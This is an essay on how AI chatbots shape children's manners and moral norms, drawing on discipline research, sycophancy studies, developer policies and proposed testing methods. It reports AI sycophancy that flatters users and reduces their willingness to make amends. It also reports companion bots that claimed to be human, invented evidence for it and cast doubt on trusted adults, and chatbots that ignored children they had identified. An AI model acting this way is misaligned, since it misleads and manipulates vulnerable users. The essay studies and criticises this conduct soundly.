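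A few experiments avoid this problem by having an adult give reasons to some children and not to others. In the 1960s, Ross Parke stopped boys from touching certain toys by sounding a loud buzzer, then left them alone with the toys. Boys who had also heard a reason, such as that the toy might break, resisted better. Leon Kuczynski (1983) told nine- and ten-year-olds not to look at some toys while they did a dull job. When he left them alone, children who had heard how their looking would affect someone else kept to the rule better than those who had heard no reason. These results cover only a few minutes in a laboratory, but they show that reasons can affect what children do when nobody is watching.

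A machine that gives verdicts without reasons is like a parent who says "because I said so", except that it can't punish the child. The doll My Friend Cayla told children that teasing was OK but never said why. A chatbot that refuses a request with "I can't help with that" also gives no reason. A child may comply because she has no alternative, and learn only which requests the chatbot refuses.

The research on discipline suggests that the benefit of giving a child a reason shows up later, when the child has to decide alone. The adults in Krügel's experiment followed a chatbot's moral advice equally readily with and without reasons, but the experiment measured only the judgements they gave on the spot. Advice without reasons could therefore be just as persuasive at the time but less useful to the child later.

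Chatbots have some advantages in explaining rules to children. They can patiently repeat an explanation many times, which few parents can do. They can also point to the person affected, which Hoffman thought was the most important part of the explanation. A chatbot that answers "Is it OK to read my sister's diary?" with "How would she feel if she found out?" is using a mild form of induction.

A chatbot explains from a weaker position than a parent, though. A father can see the crying sister and make his son look at her. A chatbot usually has only the boy's account, and he may say she started it. The boy also has a reason to listen to his father, because he cares what his father thinks of him. Hoffman's theory was about parents, and an explanation may not work as well when it comes from a machine whose disapproval has no consequences for the child.

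### A friend who always takes your side

Many children talk to chatbots about their quarrels. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), a British survey, found that 23 per cent of children who used chatbots had asked one for advice, and 35 per cent said it felt like talking to a friend. A good friend will sometimes say "I think you were a bit mean to her." Language models tell users they were in the wrong less often than people do because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

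The best evidence on how sycophancy affects people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases, and the forum is unlikely to have been wrong that often.

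A model can flatter a user while contradicting her. If she writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies that she did what was right for her, it has disagreed with her words but told her what she hoped to hear. Tests that check only whether a model agrees with false statements would miss this.

The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read about a made-up conflict and imagined themselves as the person the forum had judged to be wrong. They then read a chatbot's reply, which either approved of what they had done or sided with the forum. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either agreeable or not. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising or behaving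 differently.

| Agreeable chatbot compared with the other one | Made-up conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people felt | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, and a half-point drop in willingness to apologise is modest. But that drop followed a single conversation, and people can have such conversations every day.

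The agreeable chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues think this may be why people became less willing to make amends. The warm chatbot that American adolescents preferred in the study by Kim, Xie and Yang also tended to leave out the other person's perspective.

These experiments have limits besides the small size of the second effect. They compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one but had no group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot, so they can't show whether the agreeable one made people more stubborn, the critical one made them more willing to apologise, or both. They also recorded what participants said they intended to do, not whether they apologised. When people discussed their own conflicts, some of them may have been in the right.

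Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an extended version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and found much the same results. According to the technology site The Decoder, the effect was no weaker when the reply had a neutral, machine-like tone or when people were told it came from an AI. Reminding a child that it's only a computer is therefore probably not enough to protect her on its own.

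All of these participants were adults, and it isn't clear whether children would be affected more or less. Children have had less practice at seeing a quarrel from the other side, so they may depend more on somebody to raise it. On the other hand, a nine-year-old who has decided she did nothing wrong will see the other child at school the next morning and may hear that child's side, while adults can more easily avoid people they have fallen out with.

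Sycophancy may also be hard to get rid of, because people like it. Participants in both experiments rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so users who rate agreeable answers highly, including children, can help make later models more agreeable.

Besides affecting how a child handles a particular quarrel, an agreeable chatbot could teach her a norm about disagreement itself. If the partner she talks to most never contradicts her, she may come to see contradiction as unfriendly and take offence when a classmate says "I don't think that's fair." Or she may find the agreement dull and stop taking it seriously, as children do with a grandparent who praises every drawing. Researchers could test these possibilities by giving children either an agreeable or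 a politely critical chatbot for a month and then watching them settle a real disagreement with a classmate.

### Many conversations later

A chatbot's influence on a child's beliefs may build up over weeks, even if an adult would not object to any single reply. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions published on 24 November, considers this kind of risk and not only individual harmful messages, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the online-safety organisation Children of the Digital Age. The problem may lie in how an exchange develops, because chatbots can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance.

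*Children of the Digital Age* gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle arguments with her friends. No reply breaks any rule, but she may start relying on the chatbot instead of talking to her friends. How often this happens is unknown. In an Ofcom survey, 35 per cent of the children who used chatbots did so daily, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Only 9 per cent used them for company or someone to talk to, although a child who asks a chatbot to settle an argument might not describe it that way.

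Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism. Its researchers raised antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas in 180 conversations with ten AI systems and examined 1,800 replies. Among the mainstream systems, about one reply in thirty was high-risk. AI companions did worse than general-purpose chatbots, and harmful replies became more likely as a conversation went on. These replies seldom encouraged violence and more often supported conspiracy theories.

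One in thirty replies was bad, and these conversations ran to as many as ten replies. If the bad replies fell at random, nearly three in ten conversations of that length would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations. The researchers also raised hateful ideas on purpose, which most children don't do.

A teenager who raises a doubtful claim with a chatbot may be repeating something from a video and asking whether it is true. Checking is good reasoning, and adults advise it. But if the chatbot goes along with a false claim, the teenager becomes more confident in it after checking. About one in five American teenagers get news from chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey that the same article cites.

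## How a model should speak to a child

Developers have to decide how a model should answer children with different needs. A teenager who checks a rumour with a chatbot needs it to disagree if the rumour is false, while a six-year-old who shouts at it for a song needs a different kind of response. Most of the evidence developers can use comes from short sessions with robots.

The possible drawbacks of each habit matter as much as the evidence for it. If a habit is easy to adopt and harmless, such as wording a request politely, weak evidence is enough to justify it. If it could annoy children, mislead them or leave them without help, developers should want stronger evidence first.

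### What developers publish

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the company's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) gives four commitments behind these principles: to put teenagers' safety first, to encourage offline relationships and support, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be clear about what they can expect. The rest of the Model Spec still applies to teenagers. OpenAI says the principles describe intended behaviour, so its models may not always follow them.

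An update on 18 August 2026 went further, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It tells ChatGPT to avoid romantic talk with users under 18, not to make them lean on it emotionally, and not to suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. The same announcement introduced a teenage mode, which starts automatically if users give their age as 13 to 17 or OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18.

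Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* restricts the company's own consumer services to adults. Other organisations may build products for minors on its Claude models, and Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* gives test preparation and tutoring as examples. Anthropic tells these organisations to add safeguards such as filtering and monitoring, follow child-privacy law and disclose that users are talking to an AI. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the child's first message. Anthropic says it will audit the organisations periodically and may suspend those that repeatedly break the rules.

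When Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, through accounts that parents manage, it advised parents to explain that Gemini isn't human.

OpenAI's announcements about teenagers and Anthropic's guidelines for organisations discuss whether a model's replies might endanger a young user or help with her homework, but not whether she might learn from the model's behaviour and copy it. OpenAI comes closest when it says that its limits on romantic and emotional language should reinforce healthy relationships offline.

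OpenAI's principles also start at age 13, although many nine-year-olds already use chatbots. The safety policies OpenAI has written for outside developers to adopt are likewise meant for teenagers rather than younger children. A talking toy used by a five-year-old follows whatever rules its maker has written.

### Courtesy and rudeness

A chatbot rarely has to ask a child for anything, so those few requests are its best chance to show her how to ask. If it has two dinosaur songs to offer, it can say "Could you tell me which one you'd like?" This sets a better example than "Please choose a song", which is still an order.

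There is modest evidence that children would pick up courteous wording from a model. Children in the "bungo" study used a machine's word with their parents, and children who got on well with the furry robot Tega repeated more of its phrases. Nobody has shown that a courteous machine makes children more courteous to people, but courteous wording takes almost no effort.

Demanding courtesy from the child is riskier. Adults said "please" more often when an assistant rebuked them for rudeness, but they thought the assistant was less deserving of it. Requiring a 15-year-old to say "please" to a chatbot would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's commitment not to condescend to teenagers.

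When a child is rude, a chatbot can say that a word like "dummy" hurts people, without claiming to be hurt itself. This avoids the choice that Kahn and colleagues saw in their robot Robovie, between a machine that puts up with anything and one that claims to be hurt.

A model should also stay calm when a child insults it, because a firm reply may provoke more insults. Children gave the robot Pepper more commands after seeing it refuse a request. This is weak evidence, since Pepper wasn't responding to an insult.

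One short remark is enough when a child really insults a chatbot. If saying "dummy" sets off an interesting speech, the child will probably say it again. A command without "please", such as "Set a timer", needs no remark because no one is there to be offended, and remarking on every missing "please" is nagging.

### Harm, and the reasons against it

A chatbot should never tell a child that hurting someone is fine, even as a joke or because the child wants to hear it. A six-year-old may not realize it is a joke. The most direct evidence is the experiment in which the doll My Friend Cayla said teasing and hitting were OK and some children changed their answers to match. The doll's group had only 12 children, but weak evidence is enough here because a child loses nothing useful when a chatbot declines to approve of hitting.

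The model has to stay firm only in its own judgment of a real act. If developers also apply this rule to stories and facts, the model will be less able to help with fiction or answer questions truthfully. A nine-year-old writing about pirates needs them to steal things, and a truthful answer about the history of slavery has to include people who thought it acceptable.

OpenAI's rules for teenagers concentrate on more serious dangers. Their list of higher-risk areas includes self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Teasing a classmate or leaving her out isn't on the list, although a ten-year-old is far more likely to ask about that than about most of the topics that are.

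When a chatbot judges something, it should give the reason, preferably one about the person affected. Research on parents' discipline suggests that such reasons help a child follow a rule when she is alone, though this finding may not fully apply to chatbots.

ChatGPT already has a Study Mode for homework, which asks guiding questions and explains problems step by step. OpenAI cites research in which people who recalled and explained material for themselves understood and remembered it better than people who only reviewed it. Its announcement of Study Mode doesn't describe anything similar for a child's question about a quarrel.

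Children may also skip the explanation. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky ask how easily a frustrated teenager could get the plain answer to a homework question by switching modes or logging out. A girl who only wants permission to read her sister's diary could do the same.

Children are more likely to skip long explanations. Common Sense Media (2026) assessed Claude and found that its replies could be too complex for teenagers even when it had checked the user's age. For a young child, one sentence about how her sister would feel is probably more useful than a paragraph on privacy.

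### Doubt and disagreement

A chatbot should say when it isn't sure, and only then. Common Sense Media found that Claude sometimes stated wrong information confidently, without signalling that the user should check it, and that turning on web search didn't reliably help. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version of the Model Spec adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith treat honesty as part of being "broadly ethical". Both documents cover users in general, so neither deals with the particular difficulty children present.

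Children of five and six tend to prefer a speaker who gives an exact answer over one who admits not knowing, even when nobody could know. A young child may therefore trust a toy that makes things up more than an honest chatbot. The chatbot can reduce this risk by saying something definite when it admits doubt. If a child asks what noise a T. rex made, it could say, "Nobody knows for sure. Scientists look at birds and crocodiles for clues, because they're relatives." This gives the child an answer and shows how people find things out.

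Of the habits in this section, disagreeing when warranted has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from adults. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot about a conflict felt more certain that they were right and less inclined to make amends. OpenAI's August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would cover a child who insists that whales are fish. It is harder to correct a child who says her friend is "just jealous," because the chatbot can't check whether that's true.

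Some products also profit from agreement. Torney (2025) told a US Senate committee that AI companions keep users invested by constantly validating their emotions and asking follow-up questions. Follow-up questions can be appropriate. If a child describes a disagreement with a friend, "What did she say then?" may bring out the friend's side, while "Tell me more about how amazing you were" only keeps the conversation going.

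Too much even-handedness can be worse than flattery. If a boy says that older pupils take his lunch money, "How do you think they feel?" is a cruel reply. A model that has learned to look for the other side of every story will find one where it shouldn't. It should ask what happened before dividing blame, and if a child describes threats, injuries or fear, it should help the child get an adult instead of mediating.

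### A machine that doesn't pretend

Many children overestimate AI assistants. In one study of children aged 6 to 10, 46 per cent believed that an AI assistant can think, 65 per cent that it can be a friend and 41 per cent that it can keep a secret. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker cite these figures in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (*JAMA Pediatrics*, May 2026) to support a set of design standards. Hiniker also led the "bungo" study.

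| Risk | Proposed standard |
|---|---|
| Companies collect and exploit children's data | Limit data collection and targeting |
| Children trust the machine too much | Test products rigorously, and design them to help users think for themselves |
| Sexual interactions | Allow no sexual or sensual content whatever |
| Attachment and manipulation | Limit human-like behaviour, and use rapport only for a purpose such as tutoring |
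| Dependence and compulsive use | Cut features that prolong use, and build the child's own skills |

Radesky and colleagues published this framework in an opinion article and call it preliminary. They haven't tested whether products that follow it are better for children. Unlike the developers, though, they consider what children learn by example. They argue that teenagers learn how romance works from observation, experience and feedback, so a sexually aggressive chatbot could distort their idea of it.

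Their standard for rapport is the most useful for deciding how a model should talk. "Good catch, I added that up wrong" helps a child learn arithmetic, while "I missed you yesterday" only encourages her to come back. Some sentences are harder to judge. Radesky and colleagues object to chatbots telling young people "I can tell you're sad" because they think it exploits the wish to belong. But a sad child needs some acknowledgement, and "That sounds like a rotten day" provides it without claiming to know how she feels.

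Some companion chatbots have done the opposite of what the framework recommends. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, set up accounts for fictional children on Character.AI and logged 173 instances of what it classed as emotional manipulation and addiction. Bots claimed to be human, invented evidence for it and cast doubt on trusted adults who disagreed. Some claimed to have felt abandoned while the child was away. The count shows that an account in a child's name could receive such replies, but not how often an ordinary child would.

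OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out letting a model pretend to be human. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the constitution's rule that Claude should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. A six-year-old who has never wondered won't ask, but Anthropic separately requires organisations serving minors to disclose that they use AI, which would cover her. OpenAI puts reminders into the teenage version of ChatGPT that it is AI, whether or not anybody asks.

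OpenAI's rule against implying feelings doesn't require ChatGPT to insist that it has none. That seems sensible, because a model can't verify that it has feelings or that it doesn't. If a child asks a model whether it is sad, the model can say that it is a computer program, that it isn't like a person, and that people disagree about whether a program could ever feel anything. The first two points are enough for a six-year-old.

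Torney and Radesky doubt that wording alone will be enough. ChatGPT for Teens lets teenagers change the chatbot's voice and make it friendlier, warmer or more enthusiastic. A warm voice may affect a teenager regardless of what the model has said about its feelings. Experiments with adults support this doubt, since flattery worked just as well on people who knew it came from an AI.

A cold manner can also put children off an honest chatbot. In the study by Kim, Xie and Yang, most adolescents preferred a chatbot that said it cared to one that was plain about being a machine, although the plain one was also stiff. A teenager who dislikes an honest chatbot can switch to a companion app that will tell her it loves her. Developers should therefore try to make honest chatbots pleasant to talk to, with humour, patience and interest in the subject.

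### Sending her back to people

In the Swedish experiment that gave them the choice, children asked ChatGPT about other people nearly as readily as they asked it about the moon. If a child asks why Elsa next door has gone quiet, a chatbot can explain why people in general go quiet, but it doesn't know Elsa. It should give the general explanation and then suggest that the child talk to someone who knows her, who may well be Elsa herself.

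The case for this rests more on common sense than on experiments, because the Swedish researchers measured whom children asked, not whose answers were better. In October 2025, OpenAI added a relevant section to its Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them rely on the model emotionally. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. When OpenAI consulted the American Psychological Association about its principles for teenagers, the association's head, Arthur Evans, said that children may benefit from AI if they balance it with human contact. He also wants them to discuss their use of it with adults they trust.

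Telling a child to "ask a grown-up" can also be a way of getting rid of her. A girl who asks a chatbot why her friend Elsa is ignoring her may have chosen it because she is embarrassed to ask her mother. She needs some help first, and then a suggestion she can use, such as "Your gran knows Elsa. Has she noticed Elsa being quiet too?" Some children can't safely talk to the adults at home. If a child says that a parent frightens her, the chatbot should suggest a teacher, another relative or a helpline.

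### Should a tutor say "I"?

England's Department for Education advises that conversational AI tools for learning should not call themselves "I". The department worries that children will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* proposes that chatbots be less person-like by default for minors, and mentions first-person wording among the cues developers can control. In Senate testimony, Torney also listed personal pronouns among the features that help AI companions create emotional bonds.

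Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, question whether the pronoun has much effect. They discuss two studies of adults. In one, a chatbot that called itself "I" seemed no more human-like or trustworthy than one that called itself "The system", but adding a voice did make it seem more human. In the other, people who used a chatbot with an expressive, human-like voice ended up with no worse wellbeing than people who used text. How much they used the chatbot and how they perceived it mattered more.

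Both sides cite that wellbeing study, from the MIT Media Lab. Radesky and colleagues cite it for a different result, that lonelier adults reported more emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The two results are compatible, since a human-like voice may make little difference on average while lonely people still become attached, whatever the chatbot sounds like.

Hills and Henkel acknowledge that what holds for adults may not hold for children. Owen Henkel helped build Rori, an AI maths tutor, so he has practical experience of the problem and some stake in the answer. His team focused on keeping the conversation on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult.

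A ban on "I" is easy to implement and check, but it would block "I can't open that picture," which expresses no feelings, and allow "This tutor missed you," which does. A tutor that uses its own name instead of "I" might even seem more like a character to a small child, since Elmo talks that way.

The ban also removes some of the most useful phrases a tutor could demonstrate. People reason aloud in the first person, with "I think so, because…" or "I was wrong about that." A tutor can say "That answer was wrong" instead, but then the child doesn't hear anyone admit to the mistake. We don't know whether children pick up such phrases from a tutor, so this is a reason to hesitate over the ban but doesn't prove that it does harm.

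The dispute would be fairly easy to settle. Researchers could give two groups of pupils the same tutor for a term, changing only whether it says "I", and then ask the children whether the tutor can feel sad and whether they would tell it a secret. The study should include children of six or seven as well as teenagers, and test the tutor's voice separately. Until then, a rule against the tutor claiming feelings is better justified than a rule against it saying "I".

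### Three invented exchanges

The children, chatbots and replies in these examples are all invented.

A six-year-old yells "Dinosaur song! Now, dummy!" at a talking toy. A poor reply would be "Ouch, you hurt my feelings! I'll play it when you say please." The toy claims a pain that its maker can't be sure it feels, and the child learns that you have to say "please" to get a song. A better reply is "Okay! Could you tell me which one, the stomping song or the T. rex song? And 'dummy' makes people sad, so let's not call anybody that."

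The toy then plays what she picks. She has heard a polite request for information the toy needed, and a reason that applies to her little brother. If she hadn't insulted the toy, it should only have asked which song she meant. If she shouts "dummy" again to hear the speech, the toy should skip the speech and play the song.

A ten-year-old asks a chatbot to write a message telling the group chat that Mia can't sit with them any more because she is annoying. A polite version, such as "Hi everyone! We've decided to keep our table small this term", is a poor reply because it makes the cruelty easier to send. "I can't help with bullying" is also a poor reply. It gives no reason and calls the child a bully, and the child can quickly type the message without help.

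The chatbot could instead say, "I won't write that one. Mia would find out that everybody had been told to leave her out, and that's a horrible thing to read. What does she do that annoys you? If it's something like grabbing your food, I can help you tell her to stop."

This reply refuses the harmful part, says who it would hurt and offers help with what may be a fair complaint. It doesn't order the girl to be friends with Mia, since children can choose who they sit with. If she answers that Mia has been hitting her, keeping away from Mia is reasonable, and a teacher needs to know.

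A fifteen-year-old tells a model that he shared Priya's secret with one person, and now she has ignored him in front of everyone. He wants to hear that it is all her fault. A poor reply would be "You're so right, that was toxic of her. You deserve better friends, and I'm always here for you." This blames Priya without hearing her side, doesn't mention that he shared her secret, and offers a machine as her replacement.

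A better reply is "Being ignored in front of everyone sounds awful, and she could have talked to you first. But I don't think it's all her fault. She trusted you with something and it got out. I've only heard your side, so I may be missing something. Could you ask her what upset her most?"

The chatbot starts with honest sympathy. It disagrees with him for a reason he gave himself, and it expresses doubt about something it doesn't know. He may well dislike the answer. The chatbot should have asked whether Priya had threatened him before suggesting that he talk to her, because this balanced tone would be wrong if she had.

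### Testing a model's conduct

To test how a model treats the girl who is annoyed with Mia, a developer can start with a script in which a tester, or another model, plays a ten-year-old with a set vocabulary and aim. She asks for the message. If the chatbot refuses, she says that everyone else agrees, then that it's only a joke, and then she starts a new chat and tries again. The script includes a new chat because Common Sense Media found that users could get round Claude's age checks by starting one.

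Raters who know children then read the conversations without knowing which model produced them. They do better with plain questions than with a general mark for quality:

- Did the chatbot approve of leaving Mia out?
- Did it say how Mia would feel?
- Did it offer the girl anything else to do?
- Did it claim a feeling of its own?
- Would a ten-year-old understand it?

At least two people should rate each conversation, so the developer can see how often they disagree. Each script also needs a second version in which the right answer is different, such as one where Mia has been hitting her. Otherwise, a model could score well by giving everyone the same careful speech.

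The testers also have to repeat each script many times, because a chatbot's replies vary. If it does something bad in 1 conversation out of 100, there is still about a 90 per cent chance that ten runs will show no problem. A developer needs about 300 runs without a problem to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. Testing a dozen scripts at three ages would therefore take more than 10,000 conversations, so developers use models to rate the conversations and have people check a sample.

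Existing tests cover only some of this. The models that Arif and colleagues tested scored better when an instruction gave the child's age, so a model can often speak more suitably to a child if it has this information. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether chatbots act on a user's age when they have to estimate it themselves. The chatbots could estimate age but did nothing when they identified a child, contrary to their makers' own policies. That test came out six months before ChatGPT for Teens, and Torney and Radesky still want to know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who log out or give a false age.

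OpenAI has started to publish results for users under 18 in its system cards, the safety documents that come with new models. It says the tests cover how a model handles sensitive subjects, including violence, sex, disordered eating, self-harm and age-restricted products. It doesn't mention testing for flattery, how the model handles a quarrel, or whether it follows the ban on implying feelings. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants two government bodies to write national safety benchmarks for minors and use them to evaluate the chatbots that minors use most. Such benchmarks would make companies' results easier to compare, but if they also covered only dangerous content, a model could pass even if it always took the child's side in a quarrel.

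Some researchers have measured how well a model teaches rather than how well it avoids harm. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) began with a seven-week study of how 23 Brazilian children (aged 9 to 11), parents and teachers used conversational agents. Figueiredo turned the ways parents helped with homework into conversation "recipes" that set when a small OpenAI model should ask and when it should explain. She then compared the recipes with ordinary prompting in 1,200 simulated exchanges.

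The recipes did better on every measure of support, including how many questions the model asked, how deep and varied they were, and how well the reading level suited the child. This is a practical way to improve replies, and developers could write similar recipes for quarrels. But instructions to ask questions will produce more questions. No child took part in the 1,200 exchanges, so the results don't show whether a child would have thought harder or got bored.

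Every test in which people or models rate replies has the same gap. A simulated child answers each question and never wanders off. Giving a good reason is the first step by which a chatbot might affect how a child treats people. Raters can judge that step, but they can't see whether a child noticed the reason, took it as a rule, used it with other people or remembered it later.

Raters may prefer replies that work less well with children. An expert who reads a careful paragraph about Mia's feelings will probably rate it highly, while a ten-year-old may read only the first six words. Adolescents in the study by Kim, Xie and Yang chose the chatbot that many experts would rate lower. A child can also hear a bad example without following it, as some of the children with Cayla did.

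Developers could test whether experts' ratings of a chatbot predict what children learn from it. They would take two versions that experts rate very differently on, say, handling quarrels, and give each to a few hundred children for some months. Observers who didn't know which version a child had used would then watch the child settle a real disagreement, and classmates would say how easy the child was to get along with. If the two groups behaved alike, a high rating would still show that a reply was decent and safe, but it wouldn't be evidence that children learn anything from it.

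## Who decides which norms a model shows to children

Experts can rate a chatbot's manners only against some standard, and families have different standards. Calling a parent's friends by their first names is normal in some homes and cheeky in others. Some parents teach a child to thank her mother for dinner, while others find thanks between close relatives cold. A girl who tells her uncle he is wrong may get praise for speaking up or a scolding for answering back.

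Children have always encountered other families' manners at friends' houses, but a friend's mother influences only a handful of children, while a few companies' models talk to millions. If a model treats contradicting an adult as normal, it does so in every home where a child uses it, even if the grandparents there disapprove.

### Whose values the models reflect

Researchers usually study which norms a model shows by asking it questions from an international opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairings of a country with a language, such as Egypt with Arabic and Mexico with Spanish.

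*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five GPT models, all of which gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later versions' answers closer to local opinion for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but they still leaned somewhat towards Western views.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) likewise found that models matched opinion well in only a few countries. The language of the question also changed the answers considerably. A girl who speaks Hindi with her grandmother but types to a chatbot in English may therefore get answers that reflect her grandmother's values less closely than if she had typed in Hindi.

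Newer models may do better. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025), which covers 18 countries, found that models with stronger reasoning matched local values more closely. This still requires identifying the right country, and a country's typical values are a poor guide to those of a particular family.

These surveys collect adults' opinions on subjects such as religion and politics, not on manners, such as how a child should refuse a second helping. A model could give a typically American answer about God and still address a Korean grandfather correctly. There is fairly good evidence that the values models express tilt Western, but it is only indirect evidence about their manners.

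### Who has a claim to decide

Parents have the best claim to decide which norms a model shows a young child. They know their child, they live with the results, and most societies already trust them to teach manners. But some parents use their authority badly. If a father wants a chatbot to teach his son never to tell anyone what happens at home, the developer should refuse.

Developers currently decide which norms a model shows to children, whether or not they should, because a model has some default behavior before anyone adjusts it. They can also test a change on thousands of conversations and undo it if it goes wrong. However, no voter or parent chose them, and some of them earn more when a child keeps using the model.

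AI companies also help shape the rules that bind them. According to the California State Assembly, the state's 2026 bills on children and chatbots sought to build on a ballot initiative from OpenAI and Common Sense Media. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI then supported the resulting law. A company's help may make a law more workable, but it also gives the company influence over what the law leaves out.

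Teachers are used to applying one set of rules to children from thirty families, and a school can discuss those rules with parents before it sets up a tutoring system. The school has much less right to decide how a chatbot talks to a child at bedtime, and many classroom rules, such as raising a hand to speak, make no sense at home.

Only a state can bind every company, including a toy maker that has published no principles, and voters can replace a government. But a government that prescribes manners will probably prescribe the majority's, and its rules may change after the next election. Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called a new online safety law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

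A child should have more say in which norms a model shows her as she gets older. At six she would probably choose whichever toy let her do what she wanted. By fifteen she may disagree with her parents about religion or dress, and she will have to live with her decisions for longer than they will.

These claims cover different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A state can set minimum rules on harm, which should hold in every home. Developers have to choose the defaults and should publish them so that others can object. Parents can change the conventions for their own children, and teenagers can take over more of those choices as they get older.

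### Conventions for the family, firmness on harm

This division relies on distinguishing conventions from moral norms. If a boy asks whether to call his friend's father "Mr Khan", a chatbot can say that families differ and ask what his parents usually do. If he asks whether he may spread a rumour about Mr Khan's daughter, it should say no, whatever family he comes from.

A model can't stay neutral in its own speech, though. In German it has to choose between the familiar and the polite "you", often in its first sentence. In practice, leaving conventions to families means giving them a default they can easily change.

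The distinction between moral rules and conventions is less helpful for questions about obedience. Suppose a six-year-old asks, "Do I have to do what Grandpa says?" Some families regard answering back as bad manners, while others think it wrongs him. Berniūnas and colleagues found that people can treat a rule as moral without seeing any harm in breaking it, so a developer who classifies respect for elders as a convention is siding with the first group of families.

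Obedience keeps small children away from hot stoves, but it can also leave them defenceless against an adult who means them harm. If a child asks whether they have to obey a caregiver, a chatbot could say, "Mostly yes, because he's looking after you. But if any grown-up wants to hurt you or asks you to keep a secret that feels bad, tell another grown-up." This answer is rightly not neutral between families that demand complete obedience and families that don't.

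A thirteen-year-old who asks whether it is wrong to wear shorts may have parents who believe that God requires modest dress. Judged by Turiel's questions, a rule against shorts is a convention, because breaking it hurts nobody. But a chatbot that calls the rule "just a custom" contradicts her parents' religion, and one that simply tells her to obey reinforces a rule she has begun to question. The chatbot would do better to explain why some families care about the rule, say that others disagree, and leave the judgement to her and her parents. A nine-year-old who only wants to know what to wear to a mosque needs a much shorter answer.

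Some parents teach white lies as a kindness and others forbid them, and both sides can appeal to harm. A boy who tells his grandmother that he hates the jumper she knitted will hurt her, but saying he loves it would deceive her.

A chatbot also shows children norms through its own behavior. Developers ask their models to be honest, so a model shouldn't call a child's dull story brilliant. It can instead say something true and pleasant, such as "I didn't expect the dragon to be scared of mice." A child who copied this would be tactful without telling the white lies that polite adults tell.

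People disagree about what counts as harm. Smacking a child is a crime in some countries and a lawful punishment in others, so even if a model is firm about harm, somebody has to decide which acts it treats as harmful.

### Twenty-four parents judge a chatbot

*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) reports that parents in the same country can want quite different things from a chatbot. The researchers interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 about short exchanges between a child and a chatbot.

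A small OpenAI model generated the exchanges, each with one question and one answer. Four other parents rated 66 of them, and the researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that the raters disagreed about. Each interviewed parent then saw as many of the 12 as fit into 45 minutes.

In one exchange, a child asks for the easiest way to open a door without a key, and the chatbot declines because of safety and the law. One parent wanted it to add, "If the door is locked, there's a reason for it." Another thought a chatbot that refused without asking for context seemed broken. In another exchange, a child asks about playing with fire or knives while her parents watch, and the chatbot supports learning under supervision. One parent would have removed every mention of children using fire.

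| Question | Answer | Parents (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| What was worrying? | The child might intend harm | 20 |
| | The reply missed what lay behind the question | 13 |
| | The reply didn't suit the child's stage of development | 8 |
| | The reply gave the child new ideas | 5 |
| What should the chatbot do? | Correct the child's understanding | 19 |
| | Ask what the child means, or give emotional support | 17 |
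| | Send the child to a parent or other help | 16 |
| | Refuse, or leave parts out | 14 |
| How should parents find out? | An alert about worrying activity | 20 |
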